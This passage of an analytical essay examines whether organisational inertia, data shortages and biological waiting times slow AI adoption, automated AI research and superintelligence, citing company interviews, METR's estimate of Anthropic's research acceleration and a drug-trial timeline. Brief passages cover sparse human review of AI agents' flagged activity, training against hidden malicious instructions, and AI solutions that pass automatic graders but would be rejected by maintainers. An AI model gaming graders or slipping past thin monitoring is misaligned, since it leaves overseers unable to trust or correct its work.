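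Training AI on outcomes also takes many attempts with clear results. A shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year can tell which ones led to complaints, but a company that buys a competitor once a decade has too few takeovers to train AI on. So outcomes may well be enough for frequent work with measurable results, but someone still needs to understand the messy process behind rarer or less visible work. An AI agent could do this by reading old emails and asking employees how they work, if they are willing to explain.

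Mollick left the question open. If he is right to do so, a company that spends years mapping its procedures in detail is taking a risk, because a later model may not need the map.

### Competition from firms built around AI

A new company has no old process to replace. The fast-growing industries that electrified first had the same advantage, since they could design their factories around electric motors from the start.

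The operations chief of one start-up told Anthropic's interviewers that it spends 90% of its operating budget on AI and 10% on people, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of their study of 58 companies. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times their current staff. Founders have an interest in sounding efficient, and nobody can check how many people a company would have needed without AI, but even half the estimated effect would be a large cost advantage.

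The faster such firms grow, the sooner they could force others to change. If they start with 1% of an industry's sales, they would reach 64% in six years by doubling their share every year, or in eighteen years by doubling it every three.

The telephone industry shows that competition can take decades to make a large company automate. An independent company opened an automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, 27 years before AT&T installed its first dial telephones. Other independent companies followed, but AT&T had the largest network and the best long-distance lines, so its customers had good reasons to stay. Licences, reputations and long contracts give banks, insurers and hospitals similar protection today. Competition should work faster in software or advertising, where customers can leave more easily. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions start-ups that ignore the rules, as Uber did with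 taxi laws, and countries with little regulation.

### What blocked projects at 58 companies?

Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at the 58 companies, which range from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the percentages don't describe the whole economy (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave for a project's success or failure.

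Companies are replacing manual work. Of the about 100 pieces of software built by employees with AI that researchers could classify, 80% automated tasks people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. The rest replaced existing software. One quality inspector at a chemical plant had never programmed before and learned from Claude that the new program was written in Python.

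Larger projects often met obstacles that had little to do with the AI's capabilities. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, says that some companies shelved tools they had built successfully. The reasons included opposition from staff, uneven distribution of work and a lack of supporting arrangements. One law firm went back to its old process after employees objected to the change.

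虎嗅网 describes several other cases. One company introduced a tool for approving documents, which it hoped would double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade people to handle twice as many documents for the same pay, and considered offering gift cards. An equipment maker used AI to translate its product's screens into ten languages, then dropped the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them. A large law firm decided against building its own recruitment dashboard because someone would have had to maintain it and a ready-made one cost $30 to $100 a month.

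Some employees also hid what AI could do. One executive found that staff didn't want to reveal that they were saving ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs. An assistant at a law firm refused to share a method for drafting letters, even after two partners asked how it worked. An employee who had to help design an automated process compared it to building your own coffin.

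The employees who know a manual process best have little reason to describe it as long as the company keeps nearly all of the gains from AI. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest. Two companies had laid people off after automating their jobs completely, and five had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI.

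### Which uses paid off?

The most valued uses came with reorganisation, which often changed people's jobs. Some companies merged the roles of product manager, designer, programmer and tester so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others made one salesperson responsible for a customer from first contact to later support. Both changes remove the wait when one employee hands work to another.

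Project managers at one construction company used to phone every building site in the morning and write a daily report for the client. AI agents now do this, and the managers spend the time discussing more important problems with clients. At one law firm, AI now writes some of the first drafts that junior lawyers used to write. The firm worried that juniors would never learn to judge a draft, so it has them review the AI's drafts with senior lawyers.

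These examples match the history of electric motors, but they don't prove that reorganising caused the gains. A company is more likely to reorganise around a tool that already works well. Executives who have just reorganised a company also have a reason to tell interviewers that it was worth it.

Reorganisation still seems to be the exception. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, found that 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed several teams. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites the consultancy Deloitte's finding that 34% of enterprises were using AI to deeply transform their core processes and products. The others were gaining efficiency without redesigning the work. Companies may describe modest changes as deep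 ones.

### How many firms use AI, and how many profit from it?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The overall share was 3.7% in September 2023, but the Bureau has since broadened its question to cover any business function, so the true rise is smaller than these numbers suggest.

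In a count of businesses that use AI, a plumber with two employees carries the same weight as a supermarket chain, and most American businesses are small. A firm that occasionally writes an advert with AI also counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI agents. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

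A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market products appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But a computer cost much more than a chatbot account, and people used chatbots for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did.

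Profits have changed even less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit. That share had not grown since the previous survey, although the models had improved a great deal. One would expect this if AI's effect on profit were limited by how quickly organisations change.

The share could also stay flat for other reasons, though. It includes every company with any effect, so it would not change if one company's gain rose from 1% of profit to 10%. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Reorganisation also costs money before it brings any in. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research on earlier technologies which found that such investments can hide productivity gains for years and then produce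 a sharp rise.

Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that business use of AI is in its infancy, according to The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents*. Many executives expect office workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, to need some time before they use the latest tools effectively.

### Is slow adoption evidence about more capable AI?

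Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be slow because organisations change slowly, while Aschenbrenner and Patel expected it to be slow because current AI can't yet do what a good employee does. The slow adoption so far therefore does little to show which view is right.

Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely might put the chance of seeing adoption as slow as today's at 95% if organisations are slow whatever AI can do, and at 80% if they are slow only until AI can work like an employee. Seeing slow adoption should then raise this person's probability for the first theory from 50% to about 54%. The inputs are guesses, but similar ones would also give a small change.

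The blocked projects are more informative than the averages because we can ask whether a better AI would have rescued each one. The equipment maker lacked staff to support customers in ten languages, and AI that handled support well would fill that gap. The law firm that gave up on its dashboard would probably build it if an agent could maintain it safely for less than the price of a subscription. A shortage of staff blocked both projects, and AI workers would end that shortage.

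The document reviewers are a harder case. They resisted the tool because it doubled the number of documents they had to approve. An AI that approved documents itself would not need their cooperation, but the company would have to trust it to do so, and in some industries the law would have to allow it.

More capable AI would do least to persuade employees who hide their methods to share them, since it gives them more reason to fear for their jobs. A capable agent could learn some of what they know from emails and finished work. The company could also offer them a share of the gains or guarantee their jobs. 虎嗅网 argues that people will share their methods if they get shorter hours or better careers in return. That solution depends on managers and would work with today's AI.

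Current experience is some evidence about the future, because the same managers, employees and laws will be there when a better model arrives, with only a little more time to adapt. Several of the obstacles exist even in companies where AI already does its part of the job well. The evidence is weakest for companies that don't exist yet, because they will have no staff with old methods to protect.

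Researchers could learn more by returning to the same 58 companies after each major improvement in AI. If the equipment maker has brought back its ten languages and the law firm has revived its abandoned process, under the same managers and rules, then the earlier AI was probably the main problem. If the new models are doing more of the easy work but the same projects remain shelved, then the main problem was probably the organisations.

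## Does AI research itself depend on human data and judgement?

The law firm that went back to its old process can't do much to slow AI research, which happens inside AI companies. If AI takes over the human steps in that research, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay superintelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to do all of AI development could perhaps create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

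Suppose hospitals need ten years to reorganise around AI. If people keep setting the pace of AI research, the hospitals will adapt to models that improve gradually. If AI takes over the research in year two, superintelligence might arrive in year three, when most hospitals have barely begun. Slow adoption would reduce the revenue AI companies need to buy computers, but it wouldn't directly delay the research.

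### What people still supply

AI models first learn from a huge body of text and code, mostly written by people, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then train them on examples that experts produce for this purpose. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial spreadsheets, so that its models could learn from the steps as well as the finished product.

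People also design practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the AI attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and the training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For example, the AI might have to rebuild an existing program and earn a point for each test that the new version passes. According to Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an engineer at the start-up Mechanize spends about a week making each task, to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, 100 engineers would need ten weeks to correct 1,000 failures.

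Some practice tasks need rare experts. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, who runs another supplier, Trajectory Labs. The company builds tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Only people who are very good at such attacks can design these tasks, and there are few of them to hire. McIntyre warned that rushing the work would produce "slop".

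Researchers also choose which experiments to run and decide what the results mean. They often call the ability to pick promising ideas "research taste", and much of it is tacit. A researcher might abandon one training method after two disappointing runs and persist with another after ten, without being able to explain why.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions on computing. Some people guess that the companies also use about 20% of their computing power to generate data, which suggests that AI already makes a good deal of its own training material.

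### Three kinds of data shortage

A developer can be short of data in three ways, which Forethought distinguishes in the September 2026 article that also discusses buying company data.

| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind it already has | Extra coding tasks at today's level of difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in the data | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
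| Coverage | Data on knowledge or skills missing from the data | How to operate the machines in a particular factory |

AI companies can more easily fill gaps in data about AI research than in data about other fields, because they do the research themselves. When a model does part of the research badly, its developer can see what goes wrong and write a test or a demonstration to correct it. To automate chipmaking, a developer would first have to persuade a chipmaker to let it observe the work.

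Even so, Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Larger pre-training runs already bring less benefit because data is limited in quantity and quality. Gaps in coverage may be a bigger problem, since there is plenty of data on how people write code but very little on how they judge research ideas. If skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens and build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

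Forethought is more confident about what happens after "AI-human parity", the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Together they would make much more, perhaps as much as a human team ten times larger, because people could leave all execution to AI and spend ten times as long planning. If thinking work and computing power each account for half of research progress, ten times as much thinking work multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of ten, or about three. Forethought treats this as the start of the software intelligence explosion.

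It doesn't expect researchers to run short of data from then on, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. The quality and coverage of the data are bigger problems.

### The human-quality ceiling

So far, developers have improved their data mostly by collecting what people already know. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and turn existing programs into practice tasks. Forethought calls the best data that anyone could easily obtain this way the "human-quality ceiling". This ceiling is above a good undergraduate's work but below what a superintelligent system would produce.

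Once AI surpasses human experts, it has no better examples to copy, so it has to create them itself. One method is to let a model think about a problem for much longer, keep its best answer, and train the next model to give answers of that standard quickly. The next model can then think for a long time and get further. This uses computing power that the company could have used for experiments, and each improvement takes more of it than if experts could write down the answer.

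Progress remains possible because an answer is often easier to check than to find. Experts already set problems that they can't solve but whose solutions they can recognise, and an AI that solves one has produced data that those experts couldn't. AlphaZero didn't need expert chess games, since the rules determined who had won.

Forethought uses invented numbers to explain why a ceiling could slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Without the ceiling, AI in this example takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the ceiling makes everything take 50% longer, the first stage takes six months and the second takes a month and a half. Superintelligence arrives after seven and a half months instead of five, but the second stage still takes only a quarter as long as the first.

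The slowdown might be small. Data in many areas have been approaching the ceiling for some time, and Forethought says the ceiling may not matter much if progress in those areas hasn't slowed. But nobody knows how much of past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, forecasts based on past trends overestimate how fast progress will be after AI passes the ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring the role of data separately. For example, researchers could train an old and a new algorithm on each of two datasets, one old and one new, then compare the four models.

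### Techniques nobody has written about

AI's own inventions could also slow its progress. Today's models have learned a great deal about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI invented a replacement, nobody would have written such material about it. A human researcher could learn the new design from a few pages of notes, but current training methods need far more text. Forethought estimates that a language model learns from between 100,000 and a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime.

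AI could therefore match human researchers at using today's techniques, invent better ones, and then fall below human level at using them. Forethought calls this drop in performance a "paradigm tax".

AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but it would have to produce a large and varied set of examples, which takes computing power. Models also often learn less from purely AI-made data than from a mixture that includes some human writing. The company could instead stick to familiar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best ideas, which would also slow progress.

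AI's disadvantage with new techniques ends once it can learn them from as few examples as a person needs. After that, AI might even have an advantage, because human experts would not have years of experience with a new technique, and thousands of copies of an AI system could practise it at the same time and share what they learn.

Forethought would be surprised if the ceiling and the paradigm tax together more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion. This is a judgement, since the article doesn't calculate either effect, and it covers only the period after AI-human parity. Doubling the length in the five-month example adds five months, while a shortage of data on research taste could delay parity itself by years.

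### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

The claim that progress would keep accelerating depends on the premise that losing human data makes each step harder by about the same proportion. In the example, both stages take 50% longer.

The handicap could instead grow. AI's third generation of techniques might resemble human writing much less than its first. People could still spot many mistakes in AI-made data just above their own level, but fewer as the data moved further beyond their understanding.

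The stronger the initial acceleration, the faster the handicap would have to grow to stop it. Suppose each step would take q times as long as the one before if human data were always available, and the handicap grows by a factor of g at each step. Each step then takes q × g times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if q × g is below 1. In Forethought's example, q is one quarter, so the handicap would have to grow at least fourfold per step to prevent acceleration. If q were 0.8, growth of 25% per step would be enough.

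Forethought's example may therefore make the premise look stronger than it is. Tadepalli's model of AI research, which allows for tasks that only people can do, met both conditions for accelerating progress in about half its simulations. If the acceleration is barely strong enough to sustain itself, a slowly growing handicap could end it.

But the handicap could also shrink. The paradigm tax would fall, and eventually disappear, as AI learned from fewer examples. Forethought also considers whether data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. If so, this has already been slowing progress, and AI would speed up relative to past trends once it was above the ceiling. Forethought considers a sudden change more likely, because extracting existing knowledge is a different activity from creating new knowledge. That seems right for expert demonstrations but is less clear for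 practice tasks, since experts already write some that they can't solve.

Researchers could test the premise before an intelligence explosion begins. They could invent a programming language that appears nowhere in the training data, give successive models the same short manual, and compare how well each model programs in the new language and in Python. If the gap narrowed with each model, that would suggest the handicap was shrinking. But one invented language would be an easy test, because it would probably resemble existing languages more than a new kind of AI would resemble the Transformer.

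### Would AI improve only at what it can measure?

Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in most other fields would soon follow. AI that improves itself inside a data centre would have to judge its progress by tests. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed argues that the AI's scores could keep rising without an equal improvement in its ability to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

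The argument starts from the claim that models do best at tasks they have been able to practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, while for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, can write fluently about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

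Better sample efficiency would let AI learn more from each example, but it wouldn't help where there are no examples. Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience, because to simulate a peace negotiation realistically, for instance, it would already have to know how the negotiators would respond. Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, a company can't be sure how many people will buy a new product until it goes on sale. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no central planner could collect.

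There is some evidence that tests mislead in this way even in programming. SWE-bench tests AI on fixing problems in real software. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted.

If Reed is right, slow adoption would delay superintelligence. AI would have to work in hospitals, law firms and factories before it could become much better than people at the work done there, and it could start only as fast as those organisations adopted it. AI companies might buy or build businesses in one industry after another to give their AI that experience, but this would also take time.

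Forethought argues that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than the skills they produce. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero training method works for both games. Human brains evolved long before anyone practised law or physics, yet people can learn either. AI could therefore develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, test it on something very different, such as accounting software or an online game, and keep improving it until it worked there too. It would still need some experience of each real job, but perhaps no more than a new employee does.

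Reed anticipates this and asks how the AI researchers could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. Digital work offers more variety than Reed allows, and AI companies can also watch how their own staff use new models. But a method's success on accounting software would be weaker evidence that it would work in a peace negotiation, where the other side may lie and nobody gets a second try.

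The argument from Hayek also applies to people, since even an experienced manager has to launch a product to learn whether it sells. An AI system that learned as much from each launch as the best manager, and shared the lesson with thousands of copies, could still become far better than any management team, though it would have to wait for the launches. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to expect delays in each field than to expect a lasting gap between AI's research ability and its other abilities. Reed doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and expects the world to look very different in 50 years.

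In Transformer, Reed argues that a lack of recorded experience would slow the automation of AI research. The work includes coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and having good research taste, and nobody has recorded how people do these things. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed expects that AI companies would need months of recordings, fail the first time and have to try again. Such difficulties might add several years.

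Chipmaking is a poor example here because a software intelligence explosion uses existing chips. Coordinating projects and choosing between ideas are harder to leave out. Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that human learning proves much better sample efficiency is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. One side thinks AI could begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other thinks it might take five years, twenty or longer.

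### How fast is AI research accelerating?

Anthropic let METR examine its research between August and October 2026, and METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

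METR's main measure is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

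The acceleration is easier to see inside the company than outside it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

METR guesses that AI's help caused about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and part of the gain then comes from the computers. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

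(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles effective research labour and nothing else changes, research progresses about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, the rate of progress doubles. In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The exact share depends on how much computing power Anthropic added.

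Computing power also limits AI research, even if people do little of the work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that research labour can easily replace computing power in one version of its model, but not in a version based on experiments at the scale of leading systems. On one set of assumptions, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that this limit cuts the returns to research to about a third, which would be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

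People still played an important part in the research that METR examined. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The steps that relied on people didn't prevent a large acceleration, but by Amdahl's law they could still limit a larger one.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell, for instance, how METR weighed a shortage of good research ideas against a shortage of computers.

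METR's estimate also does little to settle the dispute between Forethought and Reed, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where Reed would expect AI research to produce the fastest gains. Tests of work that is harder to measure, repeated over the same period, would be more informative.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic tries to measure the human share of its research more directly. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents.

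IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, then grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Work counts as "led" by AI if AI can do most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. AI did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

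The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages depend on ratings by Claude. A model might overrate its own contribution, or miss a conversation in which a researcher changed the plan. Outside experts could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research became. If the AI-led tasks had once taken 26% of all research time and now took none, research that depended on people's time would speed up by only 35%. The speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller because people still supervise the ones AI leads.

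Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Todd considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. AI already collaborates on most tasks, so a modest improvement could move many of them into the AI-led group at once. The last tasks may take much longer to automate, especially if people still do them because they require judgement that AI lacks.

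Anthropic has already reduced human review of its AI agents' activity to a small sample. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of that activity each week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A company could handle research results the same way, with AI reading most of them and people judging only a few, but the AI would have to be able to recognise which results were important.

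### Can AI tell good research from bad?

Forethought suggests that AI systems could do a huge amount of research but still show "critically flawed judgement" without a person to direct them. In Transformer, Reed expects even a very good automated researcher to be worse at coming up with new paradigms than at other work, though neither source supports its claim with measurements.

Researchers could test a model's judgement by giving it 100 pairs of research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experts preferred. A model that guessed would match the experts on 50 pairs on average, and on 60 or more about 3% of the time. But if ten models all guessed, at least one would match 60 or more about a quarter of the time, so a single score of 60 among many models would be weak evidence of skill.

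More pairs would solve that problem, but the test still couldn't show whether the experts were right. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The subject of the proposals would matter too, since a model could be good at choosing experiments that raise test scores but bad at choosing ones that make AI safer.

A better test would be to have people and models choose between two proposals, then carry out both to see which worked. AI companies could do this thousands of times with small experiments on training methods, which may produce results within days, and then train models on the outcomes. Testing proposals for controlling superintelligent systems would be much harder, because researchers may not know whether a proposal works until such a system exists. AI might therefore learn to choose experiments that make models more capable long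 before it can choose those that make them safer.

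## Could human bottlenecks restrain a superintelligent system?

An AI that learned to direct its own research and became superintelligent would still have to wait for cells to grow, and perhaps for officials to give their approval. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks which of these delays would matter and how long they would last.

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory work. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Together they would probably count as superintelligent. Amodei rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

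### What limits a very intelligent system?

Amodei thinks more intelligence helps little when something else it needs has run out, just as more pilots help little when an air force has no planes left. He names five things that could run short or otherwise limit what intelligence can do.

| Limit | Example | Could persuasion, planning or money ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Partly, by running more experiments at once or choosing them better |
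| Missing data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between theories | Yes, but someone has to build the accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hardly |
| Human constraints | Trial rules, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Yes, in principle |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Complexity is a harder limit than it may seem, because small measurement errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days.

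The speed of the outside world matters most when each experiment depends on the last. If a treatment needs eight rounds of animal experiments and each round takes three months, the work takes two years even if AI plans every round instantly. Running a thousand such projects at once would produce more treatments, but each would still take two years. A better scientist might need only four rounds, which would cut the time to one year. This is why Amodei takes seriously the idea of a thousand years of biological progress within five to ten years, but doubts that a hundred years of progress could happen in one.

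Amodei's main forecast is the more modest one that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years. It assumes that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. However, they spent part of that time on experiments that showed how CRISPR cuts DNA, and a smarter researcher would have needed those results too.

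Amodei expects the other limits to greatly restrict what intelligence can achieve at first. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, though some would never disappear. When drug trials are slow, for example, AI might help improve the trial system or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or it might develop laboratory models that make human trials less necessary.

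Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economics blog's reply to Amodei's essay, agrees with much of it but predicts slower progress, arguing that human failings, institutions and laws are bigger obstacles than he suggests. Some of Amodei's own examples support this view. Regulation and public fear have limited nuclear power and supersonic flight for decades, even though both work and many clever people and rich companies wanted them to succeed. Amodei argues that medicine is different because people generally use a new drug once it exists.

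### How fast could an AI-designed drug reach patients?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that Insilico identified the protein TNIK at the end of 2019. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that the company had a molecule ready for formal safety testing roughly 18 months later. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years. The company's chief executive told reporters that after this stage, "you're moving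 with the speed of traffic".

The final trial, Phase III, will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The table uses the company's planned dates for the trial and the steps after it. Proffitt gives September 2025 as the planned date for the first patient, but the company only launched the trial in July 2026, so the planned date was almost certainly September 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Months | What takes the time |
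|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | AI and laboratory work |
| Safety studies and early trials | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 63 | A mixture |
| Enrolling Phase III patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Patient recruitment |
| Treating the last patient to enrol | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 | Biological waiting |
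| Analysing results and preparing the application | November 2029 to March 2030 | 4 | Paperwork |
| Deciding whether to approve the drug | March to September 2030 | 6 | Regulatory review |

The whole path takes 129 months, or almost eleven years, if the trial succeeds and nothing runs late.

It is hard to tell how much of the 63 months of early testing was due to biology. The testing included a trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a Phase IIa trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Long animal safety studies commonly last six to nine months. If the animal studies took nine months, ran one after the other with Phase IIa, and everything else overlapped with them, biology would account for about 12 of the 63 months.

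With that assumption, the path would take 42 months if every human step after the design stage took no time. Those months consist of 18 for design, 12 for early biological waiting and 12 for treatment in Phase III. If only AI's thinking took no time, the path would still take at least 111 months, and probably longer, because chemists spent part of the 18 design months making and testing molecules. Removing the human steps would make the path about three times as fast, while infinitely fast thinking would make it less than 1.2 times as fast. Doing both would leave about two years of biological waiting.

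A superintelligent system could also shorten some of the human steps. Recruitment is the longest step in Phase III, but there is no shortage of patients. The trial is taking place in China, where about 95,000 people would develop the disease each year if new cases were as common as in the United States. The company expects to use about 50 trial sites, so each needs to enrol only one patient every four months. At the same pace per site, 200 sites would finish recruiting in six and a half months instead of 26. This would take money and planning, and each additional hospital would have to agree.

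More effective drugs could also be tested faster. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the size of the effect, so if a drug worked twice as well, researchers could detect its benefit with 80 patients instead of 320. But they would learn much less about its safety from 80 patients than from 320. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers need to give the drug to about 3,000 people.

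Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could realistically go from start to finish in about a year, and points out that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. A year seems too short for a slow disease like pulmonary fibrosis, where one round of treatment in the final trial takes that long. Researchers could shorten the treatment period if an early measurement reliably predicted patients' later health. In a Phase IIa trial, Insilico Medicine found that after 12 weeks, patients on the most effective dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But researchers have to follow patients for longer at least once to find out whether such a gain predicts longer survival.

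Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip Phase IIb, a larger trial that often helps to choose the dose, and go straight to Phase III in China. This saves time but increases the risk that Phase III will fail, since each group in Phase IIa had only about 18 patients.

Regulators have been shortening their part of the process too. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a voucher scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. That September, China's regulator introduced a track under which it decides within 30 working days, rather than 60, whether a trial of certain innovative drugs may begin. In February 2026, the FDA's leaders said that one main trial, rather than two, would become the usual basis for approval. New British rules, in force since April 2026,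 require a single application for both the regulator's review and the ethics committee's.

These changes would make only a modest difference to rentosertib's remaining path. If the final review took two months instead of six, the four years from the first Phase III patient to approval would shrink by about 8%. The changes do show that governments can choose to cut review times without help from superintelligent AI. Further cuts would have to come mainly from shortening patient recruitment, which regulators can't do by working faster.

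### Could it do without existing institutions?

A superintelligent system might not try to speed up existing companies. A reader who objected to Sarah Constantin's essay on data integration expected such a system to do its own research and leapfrog existing technology. It could then start new companies without having to persuade a manufacturer to share its files.

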